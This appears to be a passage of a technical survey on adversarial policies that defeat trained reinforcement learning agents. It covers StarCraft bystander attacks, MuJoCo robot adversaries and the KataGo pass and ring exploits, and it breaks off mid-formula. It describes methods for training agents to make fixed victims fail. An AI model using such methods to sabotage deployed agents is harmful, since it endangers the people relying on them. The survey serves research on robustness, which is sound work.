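# Adversarial policies against reinforcement learning agents in multi-party open systems

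## Agents, parties and the kinds of attacker

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that one agent learns in order to make another trained agent fail. The attacker acts only in the environment the two share and does not alter the victim's code or sensors. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in the strategy game StarCraft II. A trained team of eight marines won 95% of its battles against eight marines controlled by the game's built-in program. The researchers then trained a few other marines, which belonged to neither army and did the team no direct harm, to disturb it, and the team's win rate fell to 8%.

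### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, which in the StarCraft battle includes the position and health of every unit on the map. The agent receives an observation, which may show all or only part of the state, and chooses an action, such as moving north or firing at a particular enemy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the designer has tied to success at the task. One run from start to finish is an episode. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode may end when the robot reaches its goal or falls over. Some tasks, such as traffic control, have no natural stopping point.

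A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions: π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network does the choosing. Some algorithms train the network to output action probabilities directly. Others train it to estimate each action's Q-value, meaning the return to expect after taking that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Either way the rule ends up as a large set of numerical weights that no person wrote, and its makers mostly find out how it behaves in an odd situation by putting it in one.

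Much of the theory assumes the Markov property, which means that the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the past adds no further information. When an agent sees only part of the state, its past observations can help. For example, a driver who sees a car pass behind a lorry has to remember that it is still there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts a naive policy, which acts only on the latest observation, with a better one that estimates the hidden part of the state from the whole history of observations and actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, includes this memory in its basic definition of an agent, as an internal state that the agent updates after each observation. In the StarCraft work, victims and attackers both normally see only part of the state.

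An agent learning a contest also needs opponents to practise against. In self-play, these are copies or earlier versions of the players in training, so the opposition improves as the agent does. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned this way. The robots had trained in pairs, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The training was long, but the opponents were all of a similar kind, which Gleave and colleagues suspect leaves weaknesses that self-play never finds.

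### Several agents acting on one state

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. For an adversary α and a victim ν, it consists of a set of states S, a transition function T, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. T(s, a_α, a_ν) is the probability distribution over the next state, given the current state s and the two players' actions. The state the victim faces therefore depends partly on the adversary's last action, even when the rules give the adversary no way to hurt the victim. An adversarial policy can affect the victim only through this influence on the state.

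The agents' rewards determine what kind of game they are playing. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss, and fully cooperative if every agent receives the same team reward. Most shared environments fall between the two. For example, drivers on a motorway have different destinations, but they all want to avoid a crash.

Peng and colleagues define a multi-party open system as an environment where people can freely deploy agents, which form one or more parties that may cooperate, compete or stay neutral towards one another. Their examples are road traffic and complex strategy games such as StarCraft and Civilization. They compare it with three narrower settings. In a single-agent task, one agent works alone, as a language model does when it generates its reasoning and an answer. A two-agent competition has two players with opposed aims. A cooperative task has one team and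 one goal, as in coordinated traffic systems.

The researchers treat all three settings as special cases of the open system, and infer that an attack which works in general also works in each of them. This is reasonable mathematically, but in practice the attacker needs a way to enter the environment, and a closed two-player match doesn't allow a third agent. Their test of the two-agent case added neutral marines to a duel between single marines, so it attacked a two-agent task inside an open system. The attack therefore requires a system that is actually open. Even there, the researchers assume that the rules forbid an attacker from damaging other people's devices or taking a direct part in the victim's task.

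### Three positions for an attacker

A hostile opponent competes with the victim in the victim's own task. In one of the robot games that Gleave and colleagues used, the attacker controls a blocker that tries to stop the victim, a runner, from reaching a finish line. The attacker doesn't have to break into the system, because the game already includes an opposing player.

A compromised teammate is a member of the victim's team that the attacker controls. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls one member, but cannot choose which, and uses it to mislead the rest. How hard it is to gain this control depends on how the team admits members. Li and colleagues point to computing clusters that a malicious worker can join legitimately, and also to hijacking. Peng and colleagues object that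 in most cases the attacker would have to infiltrate the team or hack one of its agents. They also object that a team may fail only because it has lost a working member. In their trials, one member acting at random severely raised the failure rate. A fair test therefore has to compare a teammate trained to sabotage with one that is only ineffective.

A neutral agent shares the victim's environment but takes no direct part in the victim's task. "Neutral" describes only its role in the task, since it is still trained to make the victim fail. The claim that it works without direct interaction should also be read narrowly, because the bystander marines do no direct harm to the team but occupy the same ground, and their movements change the state they share with the team.

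Some attackers are hard to classify as either teammates or neutral agents. *CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds one to three "traitor" units to StarCraft teams of six or eight. The traitors count as members of the victims' side and cannot attack their teammates, but they do damage by colliding with them and disrupting their formation. Because the traitors are extra units, the team keeps all its original members, which partly answers the complaint about lost teammates. But the traitors learn from the negative of the victims' reward, so the attacker has to know that reward.

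| Position | What the attacker must control | What its agent sees | What it must know about the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile opponent (Gleave and colleagues) | The other player in the victim's game | Its own joints and contact forces, and the position of the victim's joints | The victim's actions during play and who won; no network weights |
| Compromised teammate (Li and colleagues) | One member of the victim's team | The full state in training; only its own local views once deployed | Enough about the task to compute a reward in training; neither the victims' networks nor their rewards |
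| Neutral agent (Peng and colleagues) | One or more agents added to the environment | Only its own partial views, in training as well | The result and the condition of all victims at the end of each training episode; neither their networks nor their rewards |

All three positions also require practice against the victim, which the table leaves out. An adversary learns through repeated encounters, so the attacker needs either a simulator containing a working copy of the victim or a great many real encounters that nobody stops. For their physical robots, Li and colleagues trained the adversary in simulation, froze it and then deployed it. An attacker can have little access to the victim's internals but very high access to its behaviour.

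### Attacks on the observation itself

An older kind of attack changes what the victim perceives. The attacker replaces the true observation x with x′, which differs from x by at most a small amount ε, and chooses x′ so that the victim's network picks a bad action. In a camera image, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

An attacker commonly needs the victim's weights and gradients to compute x′, and must be able to overwrite the victim's input, through its sensors or the software behind them, to deliver it. Li and colleagues judge both prohibitively hard when the victim is a self-driving car. The first requirement is less strict because, as Peng and colleagues note, an alteration that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task. But the attacker must still be able to overwrite the input. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a pedestrian can step into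 the camera's view but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. Similarly, a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot rewrite the record of other traders' orders.

An attacker using an adversarial policy can only cause observations that the environment's physics and rules allow, a much smaller set than an attacker who overwrites observations can choose from. Experiments are needed to tell whether that smaller set contains anything harmful. The advantage for the attacker is that an ordinary participant can carry out the attack.

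### Why the victim stands still

In the studies above, the adversary learns while the victim's policy stays fixed. The victim still responds to what it observes, but it does not learn from its defeats. Its training ends before the adversary's begins, which distinguishes adversarial policies from poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the victim's training.

Gleave and colleagues cite engineering practice to justify assuming that the victim's policy is fixed. Developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Peng and colleagues argue that retraining takes too long. They imagine a group of automated vehicles merging onto a motorway, whose policy needed millions of training episodes and then evaluation in many circumstances. They say repeating this process would take years, so no operator could respond quickly to an attack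 with a new policy. The assumption is also convenient because it reduces a game between two learners to a problem with only one.

Peng and colleagues assume that every agent outside the attacker's party follows a fixed policy. This seems safe for a match between two robots, where the assumption covers only the victim. In an open system it also covers third parties, for whom it is considerably harder to defend. Peng and colleagues' own motorway example includes human drivers, who can adjust to an oddly behaving car within a single encounter.

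### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Much of the evidence on teams and all the game evidence on neutral agents comes from SMAC, a test platform that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues built on StarCraft II and described in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). SMAC drops the full game's economy and construction and keeps small battles. The main set has 14 battles, named after the armies in them. In 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers face five Zealots, and in 8m, the map from the opening example, each side has eight marines.

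A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side. It sees only what is within nine distance units and can shoot only as far as six, so it has to move before it can fight. For each ally and enemy in view, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type. It cannot tell a teammate that is out of view from a dead one. It can move in four directions, attack a chosen enemy in range or stop. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled the game's automatic return of fire, so a unit under attack responds only if its agent chooses to. The opposing army follows the game's hand-written script.

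All agents on the team share one reward, which by default is based on damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory. The learning algorithm may use the full state of the map during training, but during testing each agent must act on its own history of observations and actions. A network without memory of that history did as well on an easy map, but in 3s_vs_5z the Stalkers needed memory to learn to alternate between retreating and shooting.

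An episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learners. A neutral attacker can therefore succeed either by getting the learners' army killed or by delaying it until time runs out. The main measure is the win rate, the share of battles that the learning team wins. In the standard procedure, researchers pause training every 10,000 steps and run 32 test battles, so each battle changes the win rate by about three percentage points.

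SMAC was not designed for third parties. Its standard observation has entries only for allies and enemies, so anyone who adds neutral units must decide whether the victims can perceive them. Samvelyan and colleagues ask users not to change the map files, so that results stay comparable. Peng and colleagues added third-party units and designed two of their five maps themselves, so their win rates are best compared with one another and not with published SMAC scores.

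A high score on SMAC can also overstate a team's skill. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the agent's identity and the time step. On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, these did as well as policies with normal observations, and they failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. This works because each battle starts with the same units in the same positions, so a team can win by repeating a nearly fixed sequence of moves. The enemy is also scripted, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *StarCraft+* that agents learn to exploit the weaknesses of that one script and then do poorly against opponents that fight differently. Their version of the platform lets learning algorithms control both armies.

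The team that won 95% of its battles trained with third-party marines that moved at random. This gave it more variety than the original map offers, so the findings on blind policies do not directly apply to it. But random movement adds only mild variety, and a team can reach that win rate under those conditions with very little practice at recovering when something gets in its way.

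## What theory says about attacking a fixed policy

An attacker can treat a victim that has stopped learning as part of the environment, because the victim's policy is fixed. The attacker then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which standard algorithms already handle.

### From a game to an ordinary learning problem

Gleave and colleagues took this step for two players. If the victim's policy π_ν is fixed, its action is a random draw from π_ν(· | s), and the draw can go inside the transition function. An open system also contains third parties, marked τ here, whose actions go in the same way. Written out as a sum, the attacker's new transition rule is

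T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_ν(a_ν | s) · π_τ(a_τ | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν, a_τ)

where the sum runs over every combination of the others' actions a_ν and a_τ. Each combination counts in proportion to how likely the others are to choose it in state s. If the attacker's reward depends on what the others do, it becomes an average with the same weights.

Suppose an attacker's car pulls out in front of a victim at a junction. On a dry road, the victim brakes 80% of the time and avoids a crash. The other 20% of the time it drives on, and half of those cases end in a crash. For the attacker, pulling out therefore has a 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of causing a crash. If the same victim brakes only 40% of the time in rain, the chance in that state is 30%.

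This reduction is exact. A proposition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that when the others' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent decision process, and the optimal policy in that process is a best response, meaning it does as well as possible against those fixed policies. The result fails if the others also learn, because the transition rule then changes between episodes.

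The attacker still has to learn by trial and error. Even if it knows every rule of the game, it doesn't know T_α, which depends on a victim policy it can't inspect. An attacker that sees the full state doesn't need to be unpredictable, because a single-agent problem of this kind always has a best policy that picks one action in each state, and a fixed victim never learns to anticipate it.

When the attacker controls several agents, the reduction removes only the agents outside the attacker's party. Those inside it are still learning at the same time as one another, and each may see only part of the state. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the remaining problem as a cooperative one for a single team, which is harder than a problem for a single agent.

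### A gap in the proof of Proposition 1

Peng and colleagues state the reduction for open systems as their Proposition 1. If all agents outside one party follow fixed policies, they say, the state transitions depend only on that party's joint policy. This is right in the sense that nothing else varies while the attacker trains. The proof, however, contains a faulty step. It starts from the probability that everyone takes a particular set of actions and the environment then moves to s′, which it splits into four factors:

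T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν, a_τ) · π_α(a_α | s) · π_ν(a_ν | s) · π_τ(a_τ | s)

It then groups the last two factors as c and treats c as a constant. But the output of a fixed policy still depends on the state. The driver at the junction brakes 80% of the time on a dry road and 40% of the time in rain, under the same policy. An attacker that can influence which states come up therefore also influences c. Dropping c also leaves terms that are no longer probabilities. With no third parties and a victim that chooses between two actions, they add up to 2 over all outcomes instead of 1.

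The averaged rule above repairs the argument because it keeps the victims' and third parties' policies inside the sum as weights, and the result depends only on the state and the attacker's action. Two earlier papers had already handled this correctly. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of sum over the victim's actions. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves an almost identical proposition for two competing teams by considering whole trajectories. It collects the fixed factors, including the victims' policy, in a term that varies with the trajectory, which avoids treating it as a constant.

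The gap does not affect the experiments. A simulator draws the victims' actions from their real policies at every step, so the attacker's algorithm learns from correctly weighted samples and nobody has to compute the sum. Peng and colleagues' second proposition, about weighted rewards, also still holds, because it needs only a valid transition rule and the average provides one.

### Victims with memory

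The formula assumes that the victim's action depends only on the current state, which isn't true of many victims. In three of the four robot games that Gleave and colleagues used, the victims were recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps. Such a victim can react differently at two moments even if every joint of both robots is in the same place.

Garrido-Merchán shows that the reduction holds again if we count the victim's memory as part of the state, at least for victims with a finite number of memory states. If the attacker cannot see that memory, its problem becomes partially observable, and it may need its own memory to infer the victim's memory state.

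Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. One player follows tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Nothing physical changes between rounds, so every round looks the same unless the state includes tit-for-tat's memory of that move. Including it gives two states, one where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. At a discount factor of 0.6, the best response is to defect in the first state and cooperate in the second. The resulting alternation is worth 7.81, compared with 7.5 for constant cooperation and 6.5 for constant defection. An ordinary algorithm finds this pattern easily once the memory is in the state.

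This partly answers the worry about human drivers who adjust to an odd car within one encounter. A driver who adjusts in the same way every time is following a fixed policy with memory, so the attacker still faces a fixed problem, but with a larger hidden state. This no longer holds if drivers learn from one encounter to the next, because their behavior then changes while the attacker trains.

### Exploitability

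A best attack on a fixed policy may still be a weak one. To measure the damage, let v(π, α) be the victim's expected result when it follows policy π against adversary α. The victim's worst case is the minimum over all adversaries. Some policies have a better worst case than others, and the best of these worst cases is the most that any victim could guarantee:

v* = max over π of min over α of v(π, α)

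The exploitability of π is v* minus π's worst-case value. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) give this definition in *Approximate Exploitability* for one player in a two-player zero-sum game. It also fits other settings because, as Liu and colleagues note, an attacker who wants the victim to fail creates a zero-sum contest whatever the agents' original relationship was. Liu and colleagues leave out v* and use the worst case alone, which ranks policies in the same order but doesn't show how much of the damage a better policy could have prevented.

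Good results against one opponent are weak evidence of how exploitable a policy is. In a two-state zero-sum game that Garrido-Merchán uses as an example, a fixed policy earns 6.71 against one opponent, although the most that any policy can guarantee is 4.74. The policy earns more than that because the opponent plays badly. Garrido-Merchán does not calculate the policy's worst case, but it follows from the same equations. Against the opponent that plays best against it, the policy earns −1.26, so its exploitability is 4.74 − (−1.26) = 6. A StarCraft team's win rate against the game's scripted army is likewise weak evidence of how exploitable the team is.

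Nobody can search through all adversaries in a large game. Two-player no-limit poker, for example, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers instead train an adversary and measure how badly the victim does against it. The worst possible adversary would do at least as much damage, so a trained adversary can only give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues measured how loose this bound can be by training attackers in games where they could calculate the true figure. In two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, the attackers found between 86% and nearly 100% of it. In a larger poker game, an attacker found only 69% against a player that always calls the bet, even though few opponents are simpler. An older attack that uses a hand-made poker rule found 99% against the same player. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attack found 99% and the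 older one 65%. The learned attackers could also consult the opponent's policy while searching, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. An attack therefore proves only that a policy can fail at least as badly as it did against that attack, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

Two policies can also have the same exploitability when one is much harder to beat than the other. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability because each loses every game against its worst-case opponent. The amount of training an attacker needs to find a winning line distinguishes them better.

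### Why training leaves weaknesses

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability is one that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The simplest form of self-play looks for an equilibrium by making each new policy a best response to the opponent's last one. This process may never converge, but if it does, neither player can improve, so the result is an equilibrium, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves.

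Matching pennies shows how players can cycle when each keeps learning to beat the other's current policy. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first always shows heads, the second learns to show tails. The first then switches to tails, the second switches to heads, and the first returns to heads, which restarts the cycle. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and the cycle never passes through it. Smaller learning steps don't solve this. In the experiments of *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), a simple gradual method circled the equilibrium without reaching it. Liu and colleagues tried four basic training schemes on rock-paper-scissors, with the players updating together or in turn and in full or partial steps, and all four left the trained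 player exploitable.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to an assumption of transitivity, that a policy which beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. The assumption fails in games with cycles, and the paper gives StarCraft as an example. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that self-play provably converges in games such as chess, where the players' rewards are opposed and nothing is hidden. But *Search in Imperfect Information Games* warns that responding only to the opponent's last policy can fail even in these games, so the proof presumably applies to more careful versions of self-play. Gleave and colleagues' robots trained against random old versions of the opponent, which guards against the simplest cycles but does not guarantee an equilibrium.

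Developers could try to compute an equilibrium directly. For two players with opposed rewards who both see the state, Shapley's method does this by solving a small matrix game at every state and repeating until the values settle. Each game is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, so the main obstacle is the number of states.

When rewards are not opposed, the difficulty is more basic, because finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. In its model problem, the solver knows one end of a path in an enormous graph and has to find another end. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) reports that even approximate equilibria of two-player matrix games are PPAD-hard to find, and that it is widely believed no fast general method exists for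 this class.

A matrix game is a stochastic game with only one state, so stochastic games are at least as hard to solve. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that computing an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is also in PPAD, so adding states does not move the problem into a harder class. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the problem stays hard when players take turns, although they find a fast method for turn-based games whose rewards have some extra structure. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that two-player, turn-based games stay hard even if the solver may miss the equilibrium by a small fixed amount.

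Hardness results of this kind don't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that multi-agent policies in real deployments are exploitable, because they describe the worst games in a class, and a particular game may be easy. They also concern equilibria among players with separate aims, whereas a robust victim only needs the best guarantee against an attacker trying to make it fail, which is a zero-sum problem. That guarantee may still be hard to compute, since Shapley's method does not cover teams whose members each see a different part of the map. A stronger reason to expect weaknesses is that common training methods don't ensure an equilibrium and developers rarely have the means to check for one.

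### When even the best policy fails

Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because in collaborative ones, such as driving, "even the optimal policy may be exploitable". By "exploitable" they mean here that an attacker can cause the policy to fail. For example, if two cars stop side by side and block both lanes of a road, no driver can get past them, so the victim's delay is not evidence of a flaw in its policy. By the definition above, however, the policy's exploitability is zero, because no other policy could guarantee a better result. Similarly, when an attacker and a victim share a task, the attacker can make the victim fail by sabotaging its own part of the work.

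Other policies fail under attack because they suit ordinary conditions. Merging onto a motorway requires some trust that the car behind will not speed up to close the gap. A driver who expected the worst from everyone might withstand attackers better but would hardly ever merge. An attack on the trusting driver exposes a weakness that a different policy would avoid, but the developer may have good reasons to keep the trusting one.

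These cases matter especially for neutral agents, because a bystander in an open system is ordinarily harmless, whereas an opponent in a competitive match is already trying to win. Some of the fall in performance under attack may therefore come from having a hostile agent nearby, however good the victim is.

A small example separates the two parts. A victim picks one of two lanes, a bystander occupies one of them, and the victim succeeds if its lane is free. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. With no bystander the victim always succeeds. If the victim goes left with probability p and the bystander with probability q, the chance of success is

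p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Suppose the victim takes the left lane 90% of the time. The attacker doesn't know this, but it can try blocking each lane repeatedly. The victim succeeds 90% of the time when the right lane is blocked and 10% when the left is, so the attacker learns to always block the left lane. This is the simplest case of the reduction, with one state, two actions and a fixed average result for each action.

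Against the best bystander, a victim succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The even mix, p = 0.5, makes this as large as possible and guarantees 50%. No policy can guarantee more, so v* is 50%. The fall from 100% to 10% then splits as follows:

100 − 10 = (100 − 50) + (50 − 10)

Of the 90 points lost, 50 are unavoidable for any victim facing the best bystander, and 40 are the weakness of this particular policy.

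| Victim's policy | Success with no bystander | With a random bystander | With the best bystander | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Left 90% of the time | 100% | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Even mix | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

All three policies do equally well against a bystander that picks its lane at random, so a test with random bystanders could not distinguish them. A test with a mediocre attacker would underestimate the weakness. For example, a bystander that blocks the left lane only 80% of the time holds the 90% victim to 26%, which is 24 points below the guarantee, although the true exploitability is 40 points.

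How much of the loss is unavoidable depends on who can react to whom. If the bystander sees the victim commit to a lane before moving, it can always block the victim, whatever the victim's policy, and the whole loss is unavoidable. If the victim sees the bystander commit first, it can always succeed. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that a trained adversary that receives the victim's action as an input is playing a different game from one that doesn't. The even mix also has to be random. If the victim strictly alternates between left and right, it uses each lane half the time, but a bystander that remembers the last lane can block it in every episode.

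Ma and colleagues similarly describe the greatest possible damage to a victim as the sum of a part from its policy and a part from the environment. However, their formula for games without an equilibrium mixes the two parts again, because it measures the whole difference between the adversary's initial policy and its best response.

In a real system, it is hard to separate avoidable from unavoidable loss because v* is usually unknown, and two obvious shortcuts can mislead. The first is to retrain the victim against the adversary that beat it. In the lane example, the retrained victim always goes right and succeeds 100% of the time, which makes the whole loss look avoidable. But the new policy has no guaranteed rate of success, because the next bystander can block the right lane. The second shortcut, used by researchers with driving simulators, is to check afterwards whether each failure happened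 in a solvable scenario, meaning one in which some feasible policy would have succeeded. This test also makes the whole loss look avoidable, because one lane was free in every episode, although no policy could have reliably picked it.

The win rate of the StarCraft team of eight marines fell 87 points, from 95% to 8%. If another team could guarantee 60% against the same kind of bystanders, 52 of those points would be due to the policy. If no team could guarantee more than 10%, at most 2 would be. Peng and colleagues don't estimate the highest win rate a team could guarantee.

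## Experiments with a hostile opponent in two-player games

The study of adversarial policies began with an experiment by Gleave and colleagues in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with robots that other researchers had trained and published. The experiment used four two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner races for the finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls wins. Sumo Ants has the same rules but uses four-legged robots.

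Gleave and colleagues kept the victims' policies fixed and trained each adversary with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training ran for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train each victim through self-play, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive if it won and negative if it lost or drew, so it was not rewarded for particular ways of blocking or wrestling.

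In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of 1,000 games, while an ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the two robots touching. In sumo, an adversary loses if it falls, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

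The 86% figure belongs to the best of five adversaries, each trained from a different random start. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack with eight random starts and got an average of about 50%. They believe the choice of starting states explains the difference. An ordinary blocker wins 47% of the time, so a 50% average would not by itself show that the adversary had found anything unusual, and the control experiments are better evidence that it had.

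### Confusion or obstruction

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would disrupt the victim's play, using one opponent that moves at random and one that exerts no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. A robot that exerts no force presumably collapses, so the runner can cope with a collapsed blocker, and only particular postures make the runner fall.

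In Kick and Defend, the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games, probably because the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, even if the goalkeeper never moves. An adversarial goalkeeper's win rate should therefore be compared with that range rather than with zero.

The adversary might also win by physically blocking the runner. To check this, Gleave and colleagues ran a masked-victim test that replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The blocker was still on the track, but the runner could no longer see where it was.

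| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking the opponent lowers the runner's success against an ordinary blocker but raises it from 14% to 99% against the adversary. If the adversary won by physically blocking the runner, hiding it would not help, so it must win through what the runner observes. The trend was similar in the other games, though less clear.

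The table also shows an example of the cycles that make self-play unreliable. The adversary blocks a runner that can see better than the ordinary opponent does, but it is worse at blocking a runner that can't, so neither is the better blocker overall. This is surprising in a game that resembles a sport, since professional athletes reliably beat amateurs.

Adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they expected a victim to be easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the humanoid's observation and 15 in the ant's. But the comparison also changes the robot's body, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple than a two-legged one. Hiding some of the opponent's joints from the humanoid victim would have been a cleaner test.

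Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 internal activations from the victims' networks at each step and fitted a statistical model to those that occur against an ordinary opponent. Under this model, the activations caused by the adversary were the least likely, which fits the idea that it drives the network into conditions far from its training. However, a random opponent caused activations that were almost as unlikely, and it hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. Unusual activations therefore can't fully explain the adversary's success. The adversary has to find unusual observations that also make the victim respond badly.

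### A superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested a much stronger victim than the simulated humanoids, which a critic could dismiss as weak. The victim was KataGo, then the best Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

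KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead by trying possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. This is more access than Gleave and colleagues assumed. A Go program normally looks ahead as if its opponent played the way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so its search could find continuations in which KataGo makes a mistake. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search as its win rate rose.

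The first adversary exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, so under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no points for that area. KataGo without search passed anyway and lost 99.9% of games. The attack used only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost every game. They repeated the training against this patched version and found a second weakness, unrelated to passing.

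The second attack leads KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary played badly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building a small block of stones that good players would consider lost. KataGo surrounded the block with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly enclosed the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even a human with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

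The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search therefore helps KataGo, but the adversary still wins most games. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that the million-visit version had lost, each at the last point where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

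This adversary was not simply a better player than KataGo, although its training used enough computation to raise that possibility, about 14% of what was spent on KataGo. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked as a beginner on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies in those games, which must have handicapped it against humans, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

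David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this type misjudge groups that connect to themselves in a ring, which are rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. The clearest differences were in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. The same channels changed when KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions. This narrows the search for the fault, although it may originate in an earlier layer.

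The adversary was far less successful against other Go programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so these opponents kept making moves it had not planned for, which probably explains the low win rates. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy to win 14 of 15 games without computer help against a top-ranked program based on KataGo. He also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have since used the ring attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so these programs share the weakness.

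Timbers and colleagues independently attacked a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier Go program from DeepMind. Their adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Both results suggest that self-play can leave serious weaknesses even in strong players.

### Acting when the victim pays attention

The adversary in Gleave and colleagues' robot games learns only from whether it won. Wu and colleagues gave it more guidance by adding a term to the PPO objective:

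L = L_PPO + λ (‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖)

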